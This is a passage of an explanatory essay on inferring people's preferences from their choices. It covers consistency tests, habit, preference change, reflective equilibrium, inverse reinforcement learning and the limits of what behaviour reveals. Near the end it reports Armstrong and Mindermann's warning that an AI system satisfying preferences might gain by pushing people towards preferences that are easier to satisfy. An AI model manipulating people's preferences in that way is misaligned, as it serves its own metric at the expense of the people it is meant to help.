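| 4 | dahl, from dahl and dosa | dahl, from dahl and paneer |

The travellers make the same four choices in different orders. Each picks paneer once when dahl is available, and dahl once when paneer is available, so both fail the usual consistency tests. But the first traveller makes those two choices while trying each dish for the first time. The second has already tried both dishes when she chooses paneer over dahl and then dahl over paneer, so discovery can't explain the contradiction.

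In Ferreira and Gravel's most lenient test, the observer ignores every first-time choice. When the person picks a dish she has already tried, the observer compares it only with the other tried dishes on the menu. She passes if these comparisons don't contradict each other, directly or through a chain. Someone who never picks the same dish twice always passes.

A stricter test assumes that the person starts with a ranking based on what she has heard, and changes a dish's position only when she tries it. The observer therefore treats "dahl before tasting it" and "dahl after tasting it" as different options. Suppose a traveller who has tried only paneer chooses it again over dahl. She then picks untried dahl over untried dosa, and later picks dosa, still untried, over paneer. Tasting dahl in between doesn't explain this cycle, because the choices put tasted paneer above untasted dahl, untasted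 dahl above untasted dosa, and untasted dosa above tasted paneer.

The strictest of these tests assumes that all untried dishes look equally good to her. If she picks untried dosa over paneer, which she has tried, paneer must have disappointed her, so she shouldn't later pick it over untried dahl. All three tests assume that one taste settles her opinion of a dish, which isn't true of foods that take time to like.

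Tests for habit and tests for discovery treat first-time choices differently. Cerigioni's algorithm relies on these choices because they can't be automatic repetitions. But Nora may never have tasted curry when she first picked it at the canteen. If so, her choice was deliberate, but it showed what she expected to like rather than what she would like after trying it. The best evidence of her tastes is a deliberate choice between dishes she has already tried.

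### When choosing changes preferences

Choosing something can also make a person like it more. In the classic experiments, people rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. They usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

This result has a simpler explanation. Suppose someone rates two snacks 5, although she really values one at 6 and the other at 4. She will probably choose the one she values more, and her second ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4, even if her tastes haven't changed. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes a later experiment that avoids this problem. People chose between hidden holiday destinations and then found out which one they had picked. Their ratings still moved in favour of the destination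 they had picked, even though the choice could not have reflected their tastes.

Hornsby and Love tested whether the effect extends to features of an option that played no part in choosing it. They asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two imaginary politicians on the basis of trivial facts, such as whether each politician liked cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposite, randomly assigned views on abortion, immigration or trade. Participants said how far they agreed, on a scale where 100 was the most right-wing answer.

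The median answer was 56 when a participant's candidate turned out to hold the right-wing view and 39 when the candidate held the left-wing one. The medians were 82 and 49.5 among Republicans, and 40 and 31.5 among Democrats, for whom the difference was not statistically significant. Participants answered immediately, while the screen reminded them of their candidate's view, so some may have been showing loyalty to the candidate rather than changing their minds. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

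Hornsby and Love also built a computer model of the process. It represents a person's tastes as a point in a space of attributes, such as the bitterness of a beer and the colour of its label. The simulated person is more likely to choose options close to this point, and each choice moves the point towards the chosen option. In a simulation with two beers that tasted alike but had different labels, the simulated person started with no preference. A few chance choices created a slight preference for one label, which led to more choices of that label and a stronger preference.

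The same could happen if Leo follows his app. If its advice leads him to cycle and he comes to like cycling more as a result, the app's low estimate for the bus may eventually become correct. The app would then look accurate when checked against his later choices, even if it had been wrong when he started.

Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, separate three reasons why someone might keep doing something that she first did for a reward. Suppose someone pays Nora to go swimming for a month, and she carries on after the payments stop:

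- **Discovery:** she would have enjoyed swimming all along but had never tried it.
- **Acquired taste:** she disliked it at first and came to enjoy it.
- **Habit:** she goes automatically, or going has become easier now that she knows the way and when the pool is quiet.

Policy iteration can handle discovery because her utility function stays the same and she only learns more about it. An acquired taste changes the utility function itself. If swimming becomes a habit, she may like it no more than she did before.

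She may also swim only for her health. Chapman and Gneezy suggest asking whether she would press a magic button that gave her the benefits without the swimming. If she would, she hasn't acquired a taste for swimming itself.

### When a habit conflicts with a preference

An observer who finds a conflict can show it to the person and let her decide what should change. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The participants first decided whether they wanted certain rules, such as transitivity, to make choices between gambles for them. On average, about 85% accepted each rule, even though it might determine how much money they received. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, which the researchers included to check whether people would accept any rule.

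Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many of them designed to tempt people into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices broke a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
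|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that two gambles share, even if it changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference when both gambles are mixed with a third | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose a gamble that gives better chances of winning more | 29% | 21% | 49% |
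| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All the opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Overall, people were more than three times as likely to correct their choices as to give up the rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found a less general pattern. People corrected their choices to fit a rule clearly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules: transitivity and the rule about choosing A from a smaller set. Bayle and colleagues retested the second rule in a new online experiment with 451 people. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. But 51% of people had accepted the opposite rule, so many may not have been paying close attention.

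Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to see why their choices break the more complicated rules. Some people may instead reject those rules. Studies by Humphrey and Kruse found that people kept breaking the rule about mixing gambles even after reading Savage's argument for it.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar method for imaginary retirement investments. After 596 Cornell students reconsidered their inconsistent choices, their new choices satisfied almost every rule more often. The evidence is still limited. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people regard breaking such rules as a mistake, and notes that they all involve some teaching about the rules.

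These results support asking people to reconsider when their choices break a simple rule they accept, but not correcting those choices automatically. In more than a third of cases people left the conflict unresolved, and sometimes they gave up the rule instead of changing their choices.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call the result of adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together reflective equilibrium. The blogger Scott Alexander applies the idea to habits of choice in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*. His example is Bob, who thinks a homeless man should get ten years in prison for stealing $1,000. Later, having forgotten this answer, Bob says a hedge fund manager should get five years for stealing $1,000,000. When someone shows him both answers, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and change them.

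An observer could write a formula that reproduces Bob's original answers and call it his preference, but Bob would be horrified to see it. Alexander prefers to say that Bob has several tendencies, including one to give harsh sentences to homeless people and another to be fair. Bob should use the tendency he endorses more strongly to correct the one he endorses less. When none of his tendencies needs further correction, the result is as close to a preference as he is likely to get.

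On this view, neither the habit nor the inferred preference automatically overrides the other. If Nora keeps taking the bus but has chosen cycling whenever she thought about it, she can ask which she would stand by after considering both. She may conclude that the bus rides were an unthinking habit, or she may realise that she chose cycling in good weather and had forgotten how much she dislikes the rain.

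One reader of the essay pointed out that Bob may have imagined the homeless man threatening someone with a gun, in which case his answers need not conflict. Another noted that a person can reject a reflex without being able to stop it. A third wanted a copy of the person who saw the cases in a different order to reach the same judgements. This standard is hard to meet, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may end up with a different ranking depending on which choice she reconsiders first.

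*Pancritical Rationalism Can Apply to Preferences and Behavior*, another online essay, suggests criticising preferences the same way as beliefs and actions. It builds on the work of the philosopher William Bartley, who thought that people should keep a belief that survives the available criticisms, rather than demand proof. A behaviour might be open to criticism because it ignores an important consequence, or because no plausible preference would explain it. A preference might be open to criticism if the person claims it only because it sounds good, or if she prefers X to Y but also prefers Y's likely results to X's.

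The essay's author later decided that the problem had "evaporated", because whether someone behaves as though she has a certain preference is a factual question. That may settle what Nora prefers, but not whether she should keep preferring it. One commenter argued that such criticisms only show that a preference conflicts with something else the person wants. In that case, they can help Nora only if she cares more about the other thing.

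### Do inconsistent people have a reason to change?

All of this assumes that inconsistency is worth fixing. The stamp collector who pays to trade in a circle preferred each new stamp enough to pay for it, so every trade was an improvement by her preferences about stamps. She also prefers having more money, which implies that she is worse off than when she started. That seems a good reason to change, but she needs some further reason to trust this judgement over her judgements about the stamps.

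The problem is more serious if her preferences about money are inconsistent too. Suppose she is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then she should be indifferent between $1 and $2, since each is worth an apple to her. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth one apple if she values apples at $2, and two if she values them at $1. The inconsistency can spread until almost everything seems equally good. Her preferences could then support becoming less consistent just as well as becoming more consistent.

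Real people rarely reason like this. The stamp collector can compare where she started with where she ended, and will probably trust that comparison more than the chain of trades. Many people also want to be consistent, like the participants who accepted transitivity and then corrected their choices. This gives them a reason to resolve the conflict, but not one that applies to someone who sees the conflict clearly and would still rather keep both preferences.

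### Today's preferences or tomorrow's?

Even a consistent person may have to choose between her present preferences and her future ones. Suppose Nora is thinking of joining a running club. Today she rates an evening at home 6 and a run 4. If she joined, she would rate a run 8 and an evening at home 5 after a year. If she didn't join, her preferences would stay the same.

She should stay at home according to today's preferences. Tomorrow's preferences don't settle the question, because they depend on what she does, and she will be glad of her choice whether she joins or stays at home. She also can't decide by comparing the 8 with the 6, because the two sets of ratings may not be on the same scale. Halving all her later ratings would turn the 8 into a 4 without changing any of her later choices.

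Often she can't predict her future preferences at all. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that people can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that parenthood may also change what they care about. Paul suggests basing the decision on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Critics reply that people can learn a good deal from others who have made the same choice.

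Another reply is that the unknown part may not matter enough to change the decision. In an example based on work by Reuter and Messerli, a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what having a child will feel like. Her partner wants a child, the two options are equal on money, and she has no idea how having a child will feel. Having a child scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575. Not having one scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.425, so she can decide without knowing how it will feel.

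This works only if the weights don't change. Reuter and Messerli found that parents and people without children gave similar weights, which is reassuring, but some individuals' weights may still have changed when they became parents.

The choice is easiest when today's preferences and all the likely future ones agree. When they don't, Nora could join the club for a month and decide in advance when to review the decision. She might also ask whether she approves of how her preferences would change. She may be happy to become someone who loves running, even if she doesn't love it yet.

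She may feel differently about becoming someone who needs to vape. Ferreira and Gravel extend their tests to people who think ahead in this way. Such a person might refuse to try vaping if it will still be on sale next month, for fear of being unable to resist it, but be willing to try it just before a ban. A month's trial is therefore a better test of running than of vaping, because trying vaping could create the preference she wants to avoid.

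## What behaviour alone cannot show

Every method so far assumes something about how people turn preferences into choices. GARP assumes that a shopper maximises utility. Other models allow for random errors, habits or impatience, but the observer still decides in advance which faults a person might have. Without such an assumption, even a complete list of what someone would do in every situation can't show what she wants.

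### One behaviour fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and plays the role of a utility function. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

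Suppose Nora takes the bus when the chance of rain is above 40% and cycles otherwise. At least three very different pairs produce this rule.

| Nora's planner | Reward for following the rule | Reward for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Pick the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Follow the rule, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The maximiser gets exactly what she wants every morning. The minimiser does the worst thing she could. The rule-follower wants nothing, so what she does makes no difference to her.

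More realistic models have opposites too. Suppose an observer thinks that a dry ride is worth 10 to Nora, a wet one 0 and the bus 6, and that she maximises expected utility. The opposite model makes a dry ride worth −10 and the bus −6, and assumes she minimises expected utility. At a 20% chance of rain, cycling is then worth −8 and the bus −6, so she cycles. At 60%, cycling is worth −4, so she takes the bus. The two models predict the same behaviour for every forecast.

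Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because a planner that ignores rewards produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible even with her wanting to arrive at work soaked.

Offering her more choices wouldn't help, because all the pairs predict the same responses. A single bet could separate the two readings of Leo's beliefs because they predicted different responses to it. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including any bet.

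This matters to anyone choosing for Nora. Suppose a helper must choose between the bus and the bicycle, and each could have any reward from −1 to 1. If the helper picks the bus, Nora could end up 2 points worse off than with the bicycle. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other method has a lower limit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

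### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. They argue that this favours the wrong pairs:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits therefore needs only a short extra instruction to produce the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
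2. The three pairs in the table need only a few lines more than the behaviour. For example, the maximiser's program can say "give a reward of 1 to whatever the rule prescribes, then pick the highest reward".
3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. A realistic pair has to contain more information, such as which of Nora's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

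The last step is plausible but the least certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. To support it, they describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind. A realistic pair must reflect one side of these disagreements, and the behaviour doesn't show which side is right.

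The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has a very short name. It holds only for languages that can briefly express basic operations, such as picking the largest number in a list.

Even if realistic pairs were the simplest, the observer would still have to tell each one from its opposite. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length.

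Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, which they couldn't do without shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The hope is that a few modest assumptions about people and enough data will be sufficient. For example, an observer might assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the minimiser. Another reasonable assumption is that practice tends to help. If Nora tries several lunches and settles on curry, she probably likes curry, because someone with the opposite tastes would have settled on something else.

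Nobody knows exactly which assumptions are enough. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an approach of this kind, which starts from a nearly rational planner, as promising. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties.

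### When the observer knows how the person decides

Inverse reinforcement learning, a part of machine learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. It usually treats the planner as known by assuming that the person maximises total reward over time, perhaps with random errors. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have separately developed very similar methods. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

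Even with a known planner, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, Ines cycles every day. Cycling makes her fit the next day, and she gives each day 90% of the weight she gives the day before. The table shows the rewards from the earlier example and a second set that also explains her behaviour.

| Situation and action | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit, takes the bus | 0.6 | 0.6 |
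| Unfit, cycles | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Fit, takes the bus | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Fit, cycles | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the first model, Ines dislikes cycling when she is unfit but does it to become fit. In the second, she enjoys it straight away. The second model's rewards are the same as the first's, except that she gets 0.9 more for any action that leaves her fit tomorrow and 1 less for every action she takes while fit. A reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today, so the 0.9 she gains today cancels the 1 she loses tomorrow. The total value of every plan therefore stays the same if she starts unfit and falls by 1 if she starts fit. In both cases, the best plan is the same in the two models.

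The general formula is

new reward = old reward + discount factor × h(next situation) − h(present situation),

where h can be any function that gives a number to each situation. In the example, h is 1 when Ines is fit and 0 when she is unfit. If the next situation is uncertain, the formula uses the expected value of h.

Random errors make behaviour more informative, but they don't remove this problem. If Ines's choices follow a random utility model, the observer can use how often she cycles to work out how much better one option is than the other. But the observer has to find four rewards from only two probabilities, one for each situation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the number of unknowns left over always equals the number of situations. For Ines, one of the two leftover unknowns adds the same amount to every reward, which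 is harmless. The other makes it impossible to tell whether she enjoys cycling when unfit or only its later benefits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that the same limit holds however much data the observer has.

The ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, a reward function inferred in one environment works there but may fail in a new one. Suppose an illness leaves Ines unfit for months, whatever she does. The first model predicts that she will take the bus, and the second predicts that she will keep cycling.

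### Fixing the rewards

Economists often solve the problem by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. If the observer knows that the bus is worth 0.6 to Ines whether or not she is fit, only the first model fits. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the model will still fit her past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what she does after a change.

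A safer method is to observe people in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. For example, while Ines is ill, cycling has no effect on her fitness, so her choices depend only on how much she enjoys each journey that day. If she takes the bus more than half the time, the second model is wrong.

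Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to any number of people who share a reward function but live in different environments, and give an exact test of whether the environments differ enough to recover the rewards. For two people, the observer builds a matrix from their discount factors and the probabilities that each action leads to each situation. The observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than its total number of columns.

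However, Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of people is not enough if something important, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does. Whether Nora loves or hates rainy days makes no difference to how she travels, because she can't affect the rain. Watching a hundred commuters with the same tastes wouldn't reveal how she feels about rain, but her feelings would matter if she were deciding whether to move to a drier city.

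One environment can also reveal more than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with different layouts. Feedback from one was enough to recover a reward function that worked in both, while feedback from the other left an ambiguity that could cause failures in the first.

With people, it is hard to make sure that the rewards are the same. An illness may change how much Ines enjoys cycling, and two commuters rarely have identical tastes. A short list of things people might care about, such as time, cost and comfort, gives the observer fewer rewards to find, but it could omit something important.

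Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of what actions lead to, can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly treat people as caring only about the present. An observer who assumed this about Ines would conclude that she enjoys cycling when unfit, because she cycles even though she could take the bus.

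People also don't seem to discount the future at a constant rate, as in Evans and colleagues' example of choosing between $100 and $110. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

Sometimes the observer knows the reward and can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe Anderson and colleagues' study of professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so where players serve reveals how they think each direction affects their chances.

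### Are preferences more than patterns in choice?

Mentalists, who see preferences as states of mind, accept that if many preferences fit the same behaviour, there must be some further fact about which of them a person has. Behaviourists can avoid this conclusion because they see preferences only as patterns in choice.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends mentalism. He thinks preferences in economics are rankings that take into account everything that matters to a person's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Her choices reflect these rankings only through her beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have had a life with her, but his suicide does not show that he preferred death to that life.

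Hausman also discusses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Two men eat at the same pizzeria even though their preferences are opposite. One prefers it to another pizzeria nearby, while the other prefers the nearby one but wrongly believes it is closed.

Hausman also argues that people have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter may strongly prefer one candidate to another, but she only chooses how to vote, not who wins. In a game, a player's best move may depend on how much she would like each result her opponent could bring about. If preferences were only choices, she would have no preferences among those results.

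Thoma replies to the pizzeria example by describing the options as the person sees them. The man with the false belief chose between the open pizzeria and whatever else he thought was available, so he didn't reject the one nearby. Hausman objects that an observer can then no longer tell what the options are just by watching. To find out what the man believed, the observer would probably have to assume something about what he wanted.

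Thoma (2021) also gives a positive argument for behaviourism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. To treat a person's choices as consistent, economists have to describe the options in great detail, such as "coffee in the morning, on a day when I am not running late, when there is enough left for my flatmate". People rarely have anything so specific in mind and just want some coffee. Thoma concludes that the detailed preferences in economic models are best understood as summaries of choices. These summaries can then help us work out the simpler desires behind the choices.

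She adds that behaviourism lets economists use the same theory whether people choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful thought. Researchers have even applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably work differently from ours.

Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed than desires. Someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next hasn't made a choice for every possible combination of circumstances. He thinks both sides simplify when they give that person a complete and stable ranking.

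Beck further objects that mentalists can also leave the details of the mind open, by defining a preference as whatever plays a certain role in producing choices. Different processes could play that role in different people. Beck also argues that Thoma's method requires information about motives. Under this method, economists include a feature of an option if the person would choose differently without it, but the features that change her choices are the ones she cares about.

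Beck also argues that behaviourism has trouble accounting for what causes choices. Suppose Nora prefers coffee to tea, and so prefers a lottery ticket that might win coffee to one that might win tea. If someone jogs her hand so that she picks up the tea, she will still want the coffee ticket. Changing which drink she picks up doesn't change which ticket she chooses, because both choices are produced by something else, which we would naturally call her preference.

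An example that Beck takes from Guala shows why this matters for predictions. Two neighbours refuse to give money to a Christmas fair. One hates fairs. The other expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen. The second neighbour's regret suggests that he would give if others did. A mentalist can easily explain why the regret is evidence of this, but a behaviourist would find that harder to explain.

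These objections seem strong when the aim is to explain choices or advise someone, but they matter less when an economist only needs a compact summary of what people buy. The mathematics holds either way. *The roles and import of revealed preference theory* (Cozic, 2025) argues that the theorems mainly show which patterns of choice fit a given model, as Afriat's theorem does for utility maximisation, and how far behaviour determines the preferences and other components of the model, as Savage's does for probabilities.

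### When the menu changes the meaning of an option

The economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. One reason is that the other options on offer can change what an option means. Suppose Nora is a dinner guest who doesn't want to seem greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice of cake, she takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, she takes the small one. This breaks the rule that someone who chooses an option should still choose it when one of the others is removed, although her aim was the same both times.

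The online essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* compares a case like this with an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she returns and says there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. His choices break the same rule as Nora's, but hers seem polite and his seem absurd because of the reasons we can imagine for them.

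A menu can also provide information. In another of Sen's examples, someone who would accept tea from an acquaintance goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the acquaintance.

Redescribing the options can make all these choices consistent. Nora's first choice becomes "the second-largest slice" and her second "the smaller slice, so as not to take the largest". But the observer could do the same for Morgenbesser's choices by supposing that he likes blueberry pie only in restaurants that also serve cherry, and choices alone don't show which descriptions are reasonable.

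*Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests that an AI system trying to learn what people want should also learn their preferences about their own preferences. For example, most people would like their choices not to depend on options they reject, except when good manners are the reason. The essay notes that people know these higher preferences only imperfectly, and that how the system asks about them could influence the answers.

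### Can choices reveal mistakes?

Someone who wants to help Nora needs to know when her choices don't serve her own preferences. The maximiser and the minimiser in the table of planners behave identically, but the maximiser never makes a mistake and the minimiser always does. An observer can therefore find Nora's mistakes only by assuming something about how she decides.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare with as few assumptions as possible. They treat one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Nora takes either cake or fruit at the canteen, depending on which is at the front of the counter, but never takes crackers when either is available. The method ranks both cake and fruit above crackers, but doesn't rank cake against fruit.

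This avoids having to decide which of her conflicting choices was wrong, but it may leave many options unranked. It also can't detect a mistake that she makes every time. If she always avoids the crackers because she wrongly thinks they contain nuts, the method still ranks them last. Bernheim and Rangel let an observer discard choices that someone made without understanding the options, but evidence of the misunderstanding usually has to come from outside the choices.

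Patricio Dalton and Sayantan Ghosal are more optimistic about finding mistakes in choices. They consider people who ignore how their actions affect their state of mind. Suppose Nora watches videos every evening, which makes her restless, while reading would make her calm. When restless, she rates videos 3 and reading 1. When calm, she rates videos 4 and reading 5. If she treats her restlessness as fixed, she will keep choosing videos, which she rates 3, although if she read every evening she would rate reading 5.

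An observer could look for this mistake by letting her choose between whole routines, such as a month of reading with the calm that goes with it and a month of videos with the restlessness. If she picks the month of reading but returns to videos when she chooses one evening at a time, she may be overlooking the effect on her mood. Or she may want different things in the evening than when she plans ahead. The observer can call the evening choice the mistake only by trusting her plan more.

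Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object more fundamentally to correcting people's choices. They argue that many economists picture a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, whose preferences would be consistent if psychological errors didn't interfere. These economists try to help people by working out what this inner agent wants. Infante and his colleagues see no good psychological reason to think such an agent exists.

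Nora's choices at the canteen illustrate their point. Even if she had unlimited attention, memory and skill at reasoning, seeing the cake first might still make her want it more. That isn't an error in logic, so removing her errors wouldn't necessarily produce a stable ranking of cake and fruit.

The objection is weaker when someone is wrong about the facts. If Nora wrongly thinks the crackers contain nuts, an observer can correct her and let her choose again, without assuming that she has a complete and consistent ranking of all foods. The observer has less justification for telling her that she really prefers fruit because a better version of her would.

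The problem gets harder when someone else is trying to influence Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertisements that lead people to buy a product. Nora's purchases would fit both a model in which the advertisement made her want the product and one in which her tastes stayed the same and the advertisement got her to act against them. They warn that an AI system trying to satisfy people's preferences might even gain, by its own calculations, from pushing people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

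### Evidence from outside the choices

The simplest way to learn more is to ask. If Nora says she cycles because she loves the fresh air, she probably isn't trying to make herself miserable. But her answer may not match her behaviour. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that an AI system could justifiably treat either what people say or what they do as their true preference, depending on its model of human rationality. People can also be wrong about their motives or give the answer that sounds best. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

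Asking people what they want doesn't solve the basic problem either, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. If Nora always acted against her own wishes, she would also lie about them. An observer has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth and know something about themselves, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from watching them.

Regret can help distinguish choices that look the same, as with the neighbours and the fair. It can also mislead, because people regret good decisions that turn out badly. If Nora cycles when the chance of rain is 10% and gets soaked, she may wish she had taken the bus, although cycling was the better choice given the forecast. She may also feel no regret about a bad decision if she never finds out what she missed. An observer should give more weight to regret that remains after she considers what she knew at the time.

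Response times may reveal how strong a preference is. People tend to decide quickly when they like one option much more and slowly when two are close, so if Nora takes a long time to choose between curry and pasta, she may like them almost equally. But a quick choice can also be a habit, and a slow one may mean the menu was hard to read or the decision was important. An observer should therefore compare similar decisions by the same person and check whether she still chooses quickly when her usual option is missing.

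The most direct evidence would come from knowing how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is playing with great confidence. Alice decides to match his bet, which ends the hand. There are two explanations:

- Alice wants money. She estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets because it is above 50%.
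- Alice is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win. She estimates her chance of winning from his confidence and bets because it is below 50%.

Alice acts the same way in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bet when those chances were high or low.

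This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the code represent. A programmer might have labelled a variable "chance of winning" when it stores the chance of losing, which would reverse the conclusion about what Alice wants. A human brain has no labels. To find out which activity represents her chance of winning, a researcher would probably have to compare brain activity with what she says and does, which again requires assumptions about how her words and actions relate to what she believes and wants.
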